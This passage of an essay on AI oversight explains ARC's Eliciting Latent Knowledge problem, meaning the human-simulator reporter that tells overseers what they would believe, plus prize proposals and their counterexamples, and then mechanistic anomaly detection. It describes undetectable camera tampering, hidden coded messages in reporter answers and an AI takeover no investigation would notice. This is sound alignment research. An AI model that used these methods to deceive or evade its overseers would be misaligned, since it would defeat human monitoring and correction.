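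The results show that people can learn some of what AlphaZero had learned. They are weak evidence of how much is beyond them, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach and pupils who were unusually likely to learn them.

### Whether people need new words at all

One objection to inventing words is that we already have enough of them. People often extend their knowledge by combining familiar ideas in a longer description, and perhaps we cannot understand what we cannot describe. On this view, researchers need a method for translating a model's concepts into ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues reply in the vocabulary paper that a description may always be possible but can be too long to use. If English had no word for a house, we would have to describe one every time we mentioned it, and we could hardly talk about houseboats and courthouses.

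This is a good argument that a new word is convenient, but it assumes that ordinary words could express the concept. In experiments so far, ordinary words have also worked slightly better. O'Brien and colleagues found that telling the model in plain English, during training, that it gives harmful advice reduced the risky advice more than their coined word did. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new word on 20 paragraphs defining "hallucinations", the term for a language model's confident falsehoods. With no special instruction, a small model gave false answers to 28.7% of a set of trivia questions. Telling it not to generate what the new word referred to reduced this to 21.9%, and the same instruction with the ordinary word "hallucinations" reduced it to 19.1%. Both reductions came mostly from the model declining to answer more often. But English already has words for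 harmful advice and hallucinations, so AlphaZero's concepts would be a fairer test. Schut and colleagues avoided describing those concepts to the players at all.

Others expect the problem to go away as models improve, since larger models already share far more of our concepts than early ones did. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* offers some support by reporting that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although the program was never trained on human games. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that models still react to meaningless changes in a prompt in ways nobody understands, and that systems which surpass us will have even more concepts that we lack.

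Both sides could be right, since a model might come to have every concept that people have and many more. The additional concepts are the difficulty for an overseer, and convergence on human concepts does not remove them. Convergence might still help, because a model that had mastered our language and concepts would be well placed to explain its own, much like the creature in Hofweber's test. The overseer would then have to judge whether the explanation was true, and its fluency would not settle that, as Gemma's perfectly fluent lesson in Ancient Greek shows.

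## Eliciting latent knowledge: two reporters that agree wherever people can check

An overseer could at least ask Gemma what a word meant. A model that only makes predictions has no words to ask about, so somebody has to train it to answer questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train it so that its answers express what the model has worked out, rather than what a person would have concluded anyway. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

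### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It contains a camera and many devices that no person knows how to operate in combination, so an AI operates them. Part of this AI is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good some of the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video that model scores highest.

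A video of a safe diamond scores well even if the plan behind it replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. But the predictor could hardly predict the video correctly after the tampering unless its computation contained information about the tampering. This information is the latent knowledge of the title. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owners to install more cameras, but they don't want safety to depend on new sensors staying ahead of an AI that searches for ways around them.

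The owners would rather question the predictor, so they add a reporter, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal computation and a question, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and produces an answer. They train it on cases where they can check the answer themselves. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when nobody can check.

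The owners know what it is for a diamond to be in a room, but when a plan is sophisticated enough, they can't tell whether the diamond is there. They also have no grasp of the feature in the predictor that carries this information. They start with the property and want to refer to the feature as "whatever in the predictor tracks the diamond", whereas the battery engineers started with a feature and wanted to name the property it tracked.

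### Two ways to answer the same question

To see what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend directly on which, and the probability of each variable's values given the variables it depends on. Real neural networks are much messier, but the researchers want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they can reject any method that fails in this simple case.

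A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is there. The direct translator would then answer by finding the points where the diamond is and checking which of the person's values covers them.

The human simulator uses only the variables that represent the video and the actions. It works out what a person would conclude from those and gives that as its answer. If z is the predictor's full set of values, v the video and a the actions, then:

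- the direct translator answers f(z), where f translates the predictor's variables into the person's;
- the human simulator answers h(v, a), where h is the person's reasoning.

If the predictor is right, f(z) = h(v, a) on every checkable case, because a checkable case is one where the person's reasoning leads to the right answer. The intended property is that the diamond is in the room, and the proxy is that it seems to a person to be there. The proxy has a slight advantage because people supply the training answers. If they ever make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator.

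### The attack through the transistors

The owners could try to add training cases that fool people. One person operates the vault to deceive another, who watches the video, and the operator then supplies the right answers. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, and training penalizes it for the error.

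But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, who checks for all 100. Even the most thorough person would miss an attack that uses a fact about transistors nobody knows to corrupt computer memory under conditions that look harmless, because humans lack the idea needed to understand it. The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" in three cases where a thief has taken it.

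| How the thief hid the theft | Direct translator | Simulator of a casual observer | Simulator of a thorough observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy tampering | no | no | no |
| software weakness number 9 | no | yes | no |
| unknown fact about transistors | no | yes | yes |

Only the transistor attack separates the direct translator from the simulator of a thorough observer. People can't deliberately put such a case in the training data with the right answer attached, because they would misjudge it. An operator could set one off only by chance. So the owners of the vault can't do the equivalent of moving a few battery cells to another bench.

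### Why learning more does not remove the problem

Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up science, which might let people learn the fact about transistors. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that this approach could take too many resources. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, does not necessarily produce anything a person could understand. A future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, might take far fewer resources to train than a program that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They want a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor. Within that limit, people may be unable to learn everything the predictor has learned, and an attack could exploit whatever they have missed.

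A more radical proposal is for people to reason with whatever net predicts best. But the best net for predicting videos may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who reasoned with it could predict every frame and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe. Worse, the net might keep a variable labelled "diamond" that had come to stand for something else, and they might not notice.

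They would still have to match the net's variables to the things they care about. This task is called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and properties a person or model uses to represent the world. Ontology identification is a special case of eliciting latent knowledge in which the model is something like a Bayes net and the difficulty is finding how it corresponds to the human's model.

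The report includes an example in which the right match is known. In the Game of Life, each square of a grid is alive or dead, and simple rules determine which squares are alive at the next step. In the example, people live in such a world but can see only how many squares are alive in each large block. They notice that a difference of five sometimes moves diagonally from block to block, and they call whatever is responsible a "D". The predictor represents the individual squares. A direct translator answers questions about Ds by looking for a glider, a certain pattern of five live squares. A human simulator counts the live squares in each block and infers the rest from the totals, as the people would.

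These people introduced "D" by describing a role, as Lewis proposed, and the glider fills that role. We can tell that the translation is right because we know what their world is made of. For a real predictor, Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise account of what makes a translation correct. Intuitively, the predictor's variables and people's variables both correspond to something in reality, and a correct translation links them through that correspondence.

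They compare the task to receiving the program for our own universe from aliens who are simulating it. We might match parts of the program to people and furniture within a few years, and the right match might seem obvious once found. But they want to explain how anyone would recognise it as right. They also doubt that real mismatches will be as tidy as squares and gliders, and worry most about models whose workings don't divide into anything people would call concepts.

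### When a model counts as knowing something

All this assumes that the predictor knows where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. Let Z be what the question is about. The signs are roughly these:

- The question is plainly about Z, and the two answers are very different.
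- Z has observable effects, which people approximately understand.
- The model can predict how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can judge Z for themselves.
- Z matters to the model's loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss.
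- In the case at hand, thanks to that same feature, the model's loss is much lower than it would be if the answer it gave were the true one.

The two conditions on the feature together form a reference-fixing description: "the feature that is robustly correlated with Z and lowers the loss because of that correlation". People can use this description without any idea what the feature looks like.

The condition about the cause of the lower loss lets the description exclude a feature that only correlates with the diamond's location. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the diamond is in the room exactly when it looks as if it is, except for 10 cases of successful tampering. A feature that tracks how the room will look matches the diamond's real location in 9,990 cases. But it lowers the loss just as well in the 10 cases where it is wrong about the diamond, so its correlation with the diamond can't be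 what lowers the loss.

Only someone who knows which 10 cases these are can reason this way. "Robustly" presumably means the correlation would survive tampering, but people can't test whether it would survive a kind of tampering they have never imagined.

Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, meets the same difficulty through the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which someone knows a thing if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and expects the last one to fall. If somebody held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on one reading of "would" it never knew. Demski therefore prefers to ask how strongly the answers correlate with the facts. He warns that the correlation may be high in training and low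 once the system is in use, which is what the human simulator would produce.

The description also assumes that there is one feature to find. If the predictor has a variable for every point in space, no single variable tracks the diamond. Some function of all the variables does, but there are many functions to choose from. Sometimes the predictor may not track the diamond at all. If a plan permanently replaces the camera's picture with a recording, the predictor can predict the video without tracking the real diamond. An honest reporter might then be able to reveal the tampering but not where the diamond went.

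### Questions people can already ask

Christiano and colleagues aim only for "narrow" elicitation, which means getting good answers to questions that already mean something to people, in cases where the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was going on. "Is the diamond in the room?" is such a question, but "What is K?" is not, because the answer would have to explain a new concept. "Does this cell have K?" is at best a borderline case, since the engineers understand K only through their description. Narrow elicitation also doesn't cover important things that might happen but that people have no way of asking about.

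Even a familiar word may rest on a false theory. Suppose the overseers believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI represents it as caused by viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation the overseers have for such a cluster. If they ask whether miasma was present, Christiano and colleagues think the answer should be yes, because the word should apply to the real cause of the clusters that lead people to speak of miasma. But if someone had poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. A human simulator would still answer yes, because the overseers would still blame miasma.

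This treats "miasma" more generously than Lewis treats "phlogiston". Nothing fits the description "the bad air that causes flu", so the proposal in effect drops the bad air and keeps the causal role, which viruses fill. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much of the role to keep. People also used to blame miasma for malaria, which mosquitoes carry, and for cholera, which spreads mainly through water. "Miasma" might name the flu virus or infection in general, which is the qua problem again. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy, and would not reject a method because of its answers about miasma.

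### Leaving the hard questions to wiser people

An AI that makes important decisions will face questions that are not narrow, such as whether a strange and distant future would be good. Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may still be enough. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to learn, people can put off the hard questions until they are wiser. As long as things are going well, nobody should need to decide whether a borderline case counts as alive or healthy.

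"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketches how this could guide an AI's choices now. Suppose the AI can lock the door tonight or leave it open. Its owner compares the two people she might be tomorrow, using narrow questions about the next 24 hours, and prefers the one who has not missed a meal. That future self chooses among her own possible successors in the same way, and so on through a long series. The AI doesn't wait for these choices to be made. It predicts what each person would say and picks the action that the last of them would like best. The owner doesn't have to understand what makes a distant future good, because she can refer to a good future by description, as whatever the last person in the series would favour.

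Small errors at each step could add up to a bad result. The reply is that people already run this risk without AI, since what they do today affects who will make their decisions tomorrow.

### Where narrow questions may fall short

The owner's description picks out the wrong future if somebody interferes with her judgment. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips and carefully selects a ten-second advert. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Narrow questions would not have revealed the manipulation, because their answers don't distinguish a clever plan that nobody understands from ordinary chance.

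They suggest considering all the other adverts she might just as easily have seen. Almost all of them would leave her thinking that a world of paperclips would be bad, so the AI should discount the one that doesn't. But if most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, most verdicts would come from mad people, so the AI would have to give extra weight to the conditions people are adapted to. An AI also might not be able to answer so many questions about what might have happened.

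*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises doubt about whether questions can stay narrow. In an example from the discussion of it, a surgical plan turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but the molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, so the dog can't live on any food on earth and starves. The owner, who has never heard of this, asked only whether the dog would be healthy. Other changes, such as turning a dog to face the other way or mirror-imaging a diamond, are harmless. The argument goes that a reporter would have to know what people value in a dog to recognise that this change stretches "healthy" too far, and a set of answers to plain factual questions doesn't contain that.

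A more general argument supports the example. Suppose a method starts from cases that people can judge and produces a reporter that never wrongly answers yes, and that answers yes to at least one further case. We can add that case to the original ones and run the method again. If we can always repeat this, the reporters may together eventually answer every case, including those that people could judge only after revising their concepts. That would seem to require knowledge of human values that nobody supplied. The write-up presents this as a puzzle and does not claim to prove that such a method is impossible.

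Several readers replied that the method can leave out unclear cases. A reporter can answer "ambiguous", and an AI protecting a diamond can choose a plan whose outcome is not ambiguous. The response was that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of people's values. The readers seem to be right about the diamond, but their reply helps less with the dog, because nothing about the dog looks ambiguous to its owner. The predictor may well contain the answer to a narrow question like "Will it be able to eat?", but she has no reason to ask it.

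## Descriptions proposed to single out the honest reporter, and what else satisfies them

Even an owner who thinks of the right question needs a direct translator to answer it. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people can check, so she can't use those answers to choose between them. But she might be able to describe the one she wants another way, for example as "the simplest reporter that gets the checkable cases right". This is a pointer-style proposal, which specifies its target by how to find it rather than by what it is. She can use such a proposal without anyone knowing how the predictor represents a diamond.

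Christiano and colleagues turn such descriptions into training methods by adding a penalty, called a regularizer, to the reporter's loss:

total = loss on the training questions + λ × penalty

Training selects the reporter with the lowest sum of training loss and a penalty weighted by λ. If the training answers contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator do equally well on them, so training selects whichever has the smaller penalty. A penalty meant to find the simplest reporter could be the sum of the squares of its network's parameters.

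The researchers test each description with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to imagine a predictor for which that method would produce a bad reporter. The breaker's example must be possible but need not be likely.

### The simplest reporter

A human simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world, including how diamonds, robbers and cameras affect each other. A direct translator needs only a rule for finding each of these things among the predictor's variables. The owners could make this difference larger by training a reporter to answer just one question, whether the diamond is in the room. A direct translator would then have to find only the diamond and the room, while a human simulator would still need the person's whole picture.

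However, the size of the human simulator depends on the person, while the size of the direct translator depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which arrangements of bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator also needs a rule for which molecules make up a body, and the rules get longer still for atoms and fields. The person's reasoning stays the same, so at some point the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

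Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and could not go on forever, since the physical world is only finitely complex. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translating the workings of existing networks may already be complicated. So "the simplest reporter" may well pick out the direct translator when the predictor is small and the human simulator when it is large, which is when overseers most need an honest reporter.

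### The fastest reporter

The owners could instead ask for the reporter that answers fastest. The predictor has already computed what is going on, so a direct translator only has to look up the result, while a human simulator has to infer an answer from the video.

A large predictor causes trouble here too. If it has 10 trillion variables, the direct translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question. But the human simulator's work can also grow, because some inferences are extremely hard. If the video shows a page of encrypted text, for example, no feasible amount of reasoning will recover the message. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor had to make anyway, and this advantage may increase with the predictor's size.

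The breaker replies that a human simulator only has to be right about the training questions, which people could answer, so it may never have to make a very hard inference. A question that depended on breaking a code might be too hard for the direct translator as well. For speed to favor the direct translator, the owners would need training questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out such a set, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

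### The reporter that reads only early steps

The predictor computes its forecast in steps, and the predicted video comes last, so a reporter that waits for the video seems suspicious. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has gone. If the predictor works forward through time, it represents the theft before the rip. Once it has represented the theft, a direct translator can answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, but a human simulator has to wait to find out whether a person would notice anything.

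The owners could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation that goes into the steps it reads. They would also have to penalise it for its own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and compute the rest itself.

The rival is a reporter that stops as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or a person will believe it is. For example, a robber might first alter the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has altered the camera, nobody will notice a theft, so the rival immediately answers that the diamond is safe, even though it is not yet settled whether he will steal it. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training cases without causing a mistake, training will favor the rival over the direct translator.

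### The reporter that works with few predictors

A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. It might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. In another predictor, those variables could represent the weather, and the answers would be meaningless. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. This suggests looking for the reporter that works with the fewest predictors, using a penalty that grows with the logarithm of their number.

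There is another reason for this besides excluding the human simulator. If you know English, a dictionary that translates another language into English tells you a good deal about that language. Similarly, a direct translator contains information about its predictor, so specifying the two together might take little more than specifying the predictor alone, and the translator's size would then matter less.

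The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator that has memorised what its predictor should look like. Before each answer it makes a few spot checks, and it outputs nonsense if anything is unexpected. It works with exactly one predictor, so no reporter can do better on this penalty. Storing a description of the predictor might make it larger than the direct translator, but even an enormous predictor can have a short description. For example, a model of physics might contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

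One could object that such a model also needs the starting arrangement of the atoms. Some of those atoms make up people, so the arrangement has to include everything the predictor has learned about human psychology, which is not simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this objection saves the proposal but do not consider the matter settled.

### The reporter whose answers stay consistent

A person who lies to the police about one evening may contradict himself when they ask about another. The owners could likewise compare a reporter's answers across many cases. If two cases are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, the reporter is probably a human simulator.

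Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Suppose that, over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some of these plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the memory next to it and eventually the camera. The predictor represents this, and gives tampering a 49% chance under these plans. People can see the repeated access but don't think it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. The table shows how often each reporter would report certain events under these plans.

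| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% |

The direct translator's figures are what we would expect if tampering and successful defence were independent, since 1% of 49% is about 0.5%. The human simulator bases its answers on the video, where the diamond looks safe about half the time. People consider tampering and successful defence equally likely explanations for this, so the simulator reports each in about a quarter of all cases. It almost never reports both, because either is enough to explain the video. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. An overseer could notice that they hardly ever do, and penalise the reporter for it, without knowing what the memory access does.

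But a reporter could begin with the human simulator's answers, search them for correlations of this kind, and adjust the answers until the correlations disappeared. To do this, it would have to identify errors in people's expectations. Running the whole predictor many times to find them would be slow, but a model only slightly better than the human one might be enough. If the human model has size N, the better one 2N, and the predictor a trillion times N, using the better model repeatedly could take far less computation than direct translation.

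Christiano and colleagues suspect that consistency checks can always be cheated in some way, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. Usually several consistent stories fit the evidence, so people also rely on other things, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. It is still unclear whether cheating would take little work. Someone lying to the police doesn't know what else they will ask and has to prepare for a huge number of questions, so honesty might be less work. Christiano and colleagues argue against this hope, but call their argument "very far from watertight".

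### What the prize entries proposed

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The judges gave prizes to proposals they thought overcame the counterexamples they had listed so far, which did not mean that the proposals worked. They then offered counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

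Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers differ between situations that look the same on camera, as a direct translator's would. But a human simulator's answers can also differ, without being informative, if it uses the predictor's activations as random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

The most popular idea among the winners was to require the variation to be useful. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A direct translator's answers describe what is happening in the vault, whereas a human simulator's answers describe only what a person would gather from the video.

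The rival is a human simulator that passes information in code. "The diamond is in the room" and "the room contains the diamond" mean the same thing, so the choice between them can carry a hidden yes or no. Ten such choices can distinguish 1,024 messages. Cunningham, one of the prizewinners, agrees in *ELK Sub: Note-taking in internal rollouts* (2022) that hidden messages are the biggest flaw in his proposal.

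Restricting the reporter to yes-or-no answers and checking them for consistency still leaves some facts free to vary. No video of the vault shows what is happening on the far side of the moon, so a reporter could put its code in its answers about that. The owners could ask only relevant questions, but once a person suspects tampering, the video leaves much open, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter's answer to the question the owners care about could then be part of the code. The Alignment Research Center regards this as a substantial further assumption, since such a code might take too much computation.

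In a related proposal, the predictor has to hand some of its work to a model that reasons as a person would. The predictor is meant to get useful help only if the reporter describes the situation honestly. But the reporter could describe a nonexistent computer in the corner of the room, running a calculation on which everything depends. The human-like model would then work through the calculation, which might be just what the predictor needed. Turner similarly hoped to use a clever system's abilities to translate its knowledge into human terms, and says in *ELK Proposal* (2022) that several plausible counterexamples still break his design.

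Sam Marks proposed looking for the reporter whose answers change smoothly. For example, a robber might repeatedly try to cover the camera with a false picture, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

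The difficulty here is saying what counts as a small change. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the list only slightly but may greatly change the world it describes. A direct translator's answers would then have to change abruptly, and the human simulator's answers might change more smoothly.

Another group of winners proposed training a series of reporters as the predictor improves. For a very simple predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter. If each later predictor differs only slightly from the one before, updating the direct translator may always be easier than replacing it. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that starts out honest will stay honest.

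A problem arises if the predictor develops a second way of working, as when a model of the Game of Life that represents gliders begins to represent individual squares too. The direct translator then needs a new set of rules, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler. The resulting reporter would be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

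### Demski's interventions

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that uses the reporter to change the predictor's state. It works roughly as follows:

1. Ask the reporter a question, such as "Is the diamond in the room at noon?"
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that reverses the answer.
3. Recompute everything that comes later in the predictor's computation.
4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether the new answers make sense.

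If the diamond had somehow vanished at noon, that would affect later events, but not whether a thief had come in at eleven. With a direct translator, the smallest change should remove the diamond from the predictor's picture of the room, and the later steps should show what follows. A human simulator changes its answer only if the video changes. It might then report that a thief had come in at eleven because the pedestal is empty, and a person could see that the supposed change had affected the past.

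The procedure works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, but this may not be the case. A predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world might store each new claim in whichever variables it was using at the time, so nobody could know in advance which ones would hold the claim about the diamond.

Without fixed locations, a rival can fake the exercise. It monitors one part of the predictor's computation, which the Alignment Research Center calls the "signal". While the signal is normal, the rival answers as a human simulator. If something has altered the signal, the rival decodes the alteration into a supposition and answers as a person making that supposition would. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than removing a diamond from a detailed picture of a room, so the second step will select it. The rival then gives sensible answers about every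 imaginary situation, but it still answers questions about the real vault as a person watching the video would.

### Why the descriptions pick out the wrong reporter

These proposals all describe the direct translator by properties such as its size, its speed or how its answers vary, rather than by what makes it a direct translator. Whether it has these properties may depend on the predictor, and even when it has them, another reporter may have them to a greater degree. "The simplest reporter that gets the checkable cases right" is therefore a non-rigid description, like "the planet that disturbs Uranus".

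The objection to "the simplest reporter" is that the owners of the vault don't know whether their predictor is one for which this description picks out the honest reporter or one for which it picks out a human simulator. Astronomers could check Le Verrier's description of Neptune with a telescope, but the owners have only the reporter's answers to go by. It is not itself a problem that the description would pick out a human simulator if the predictor were different, because Le Verrier's description was also non-rigid and still fixed the reference of "Neptune".

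Using a description in training also makes an unwanted rival more likely to turn up. Training searches a huge number of possible reporters for one that meets the stated condition as well as possible, and favours an absurd one if it scores better. It can therefore find a reporter with a fake signal, even though such a reporter would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

### Worst cases and untried combinations

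Christiano and colleagues effectively require a description that picks out an honest reporter for every predictor that training might produce. A method can fail this standard because of one far-fetched case and still work on the networks people actually build. The counterexamples show that the proposals are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice.

If someone gave the researchers a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails outside training will most likely say what a person would have said, so even one warning deserves attention. This reasoning would no longer hold if the owners trained any of the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety.

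The researchers also left several combinations open. The reporter that stops early in the robber's case must be able to recognise arguments that the diamond really is safe, as well as arguments that a person will think so. It therefore contains something like a direct translator along with a misleading shortcut. The researchers would like to separate the two with imitative generalization, which searches for information that a person could use to score well, instead of training a network to score well. The person could then keep the translation and leave out the shortcut. The researchers consider it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they can improve the penalties enough to force bad reporters into this two-part form.

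A different combination comes close to Lewis's way of defining terms. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, a person could describe a diamond as some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. Training would then look for an arrangement that fits. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, so the description could be much shorter than a person's whole picture of the world. But it also has to exclude anything that only seems to a person to be a diamond, and the researchers are unsure whether any simple description does.

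In 2021 the researchers were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers should agree with each other because the predictor's own variables do, while a human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a coherent story. The researchers could not yet define a "reason" and admitted that the idea was vague. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

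### What ARC and others have concluded since

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later shifted its main work away from the search for a penalty that favours the direct translator. By November 2022, its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* dealt with how to tell predictions that the diamond will really stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to. In 2026, ARC's blog is mostly about estimating what a network will do by analysing its workings, including a contest to do this for networks with random weights.

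In August 2026, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and set out its plan in *Returning to ARC*. The researchers hope to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanations to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better loss. This develops the earlier interest in reasons. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but gives the second less than even odds. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

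He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His earlier 50% estimate was about a different question, whether a solution exists.

A reader asked how such explanations would reveal that an AI was trying to seize control. Christiano replied that one could use them to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This fails if the AI takes over in a way that no investigation would notice. He says that handling this case will require some philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of patterns in our observations, not just to the observations. The owners of the vault have the same difficulty referring to the diamond rather than to how it looks on camera. He adds that ARC has not spent much time on this recently because he expects finding explanations to be the harder part.

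If an AI system proposed a better description of the honest reporter, its overseers would still have to judge whether anything else satisfied it. In a 2026 discussion of which parts of alignment research AI could take over, Anthropic classed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception, where public benchmarks can at least roughly measure whether a fix works. It also cited an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on such hard-to-supervise tasks because people may fail to notice their mistakes.

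## Describing the normal cause of an observation instead of the unfamiliar one

The owners of the vault have been looking for a reporter that answers honestly even about a theft nobody could understand, but they could ask for less. They know that the camera ordinarily shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of it. They can refer to this cause as "whatever normally makes the camera show a diamond" and ask only whether that cause is at work now. If it isn't, they have reason to reject the plan, even if they have no name or concept for what has replaced it.

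### The chair and the strawberry

Christiano and colleagues give several examples of the answers they would want from an AI. In one, the AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, while people think in terms of solid objects. Someone asks whether a chair is the one she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI may have no variable for chairs, but it should answer yes, because her explanation for why the chair looks the same is that it is the same chair.

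Suppose someone secretly stole the chair at 7:05 and left an identical-looking copy. It would be false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if the thief used principles she has never heard of. If the thief replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but it would still be false that nothing had happened to it. So she can learn that something is wrong without settling what makes a chair the same chair.

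The other example is a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch. It may be unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but the owner can ask where this one came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on. If the AI made the plant too, she can ask where the plant came from. An ordinary strawberry's history eventually leads back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything strange, but this one's doesn't. For her purposes, it is enough for the AI to answer that something happened that she wouldn't understand.

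The method only covers things people already have an explanation for. If Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10 and he says "7", she expects no explanation beyond chance. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the answer even if tiny machines in his brain had made him say it. But if she asks for the capital of France and he says "Paris", she assumes he learned it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is producing the answer, it is wrong to say he learned it at school.

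### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In November 2022, Paul Christiano described a way to automate this for the Alignment Research Center. He called it mechanistic anomaly detection. For the vault, it goes like this:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and the owners are confident that it really does.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the predictor so often forecasts a picture of an undisturbed diamond in these cases.
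3. When the predictor forecasts such a picture for a new plan, work out how much of the forecast π accounts for.
4. If π does not account for it, flag the plan.

More generally, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, we ask how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary among the trusted cases.

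Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, whereas this method flags unusual processing in the predictor. It can therefore pass a bizarre plan if the predictor reaches its forecast in the usual way, and fail a routine-looking plan if the predictor does not.

Suppose that a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Under π, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. But here the arrangement changed, and the picture stayed the same because the robber made a good copy. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not fit π if π also includes the reason the atoms stay put, which is normally that small disturbances can't dislodge them. The swap was an enormous disturbance that the robber carefully engineered to leave no trace.

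Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason. If an action did preserve the normal reason, he thinks it plausible to define that action as not stealing the diamond. Under that definition, the method's correctness depends only on whether π describes the cause that the owners had in mind.
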